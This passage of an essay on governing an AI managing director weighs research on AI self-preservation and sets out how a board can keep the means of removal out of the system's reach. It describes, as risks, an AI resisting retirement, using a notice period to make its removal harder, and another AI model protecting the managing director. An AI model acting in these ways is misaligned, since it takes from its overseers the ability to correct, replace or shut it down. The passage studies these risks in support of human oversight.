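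The most systematic review supports part of this criticism. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies and found self-preservation "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. However, the review covers models only up to mid-2025. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues also think that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous behaviour realistically, and recommend investing in better tests instead of dismissing the risk.

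Models' statements about retirement are even weaker evidence. Anthropic interviewed Claude Sonnet 3.6 before retiring it and reports that the model expressed generally neutral sentiments. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Fiora Starlight, 2026) reports that newer Claude models are significantly less averse to retirement than older ones. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. If so, their calm answers would be a poor guide to how they would behave.

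A board can decide who should hold the means of removal without settling this argument. Even if resistance is rare, keeping those means out of the AI managing director's reach takes little effort. At the oven-maker, the chair and the finance director should each be able to block the system's credentials through the bank and the computing provider, without sending the request through the system or any agent it created. The contracts with those two suppliers should be reserved matters, as the overseers' own jobs already are. The University of California study is also a reason not to give another AI model control over removal, since that model might protect the managing director.

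British law gives a human director weeks of warning before a vote on removal, but an AI managing director with working credentials could use those weeks to make its removal harder. The board can block the credentials first and then tell the system clearly that it has been replaced and why. Once the system can no longer act, the board can still ask for its account of events and a list of unfinished business.
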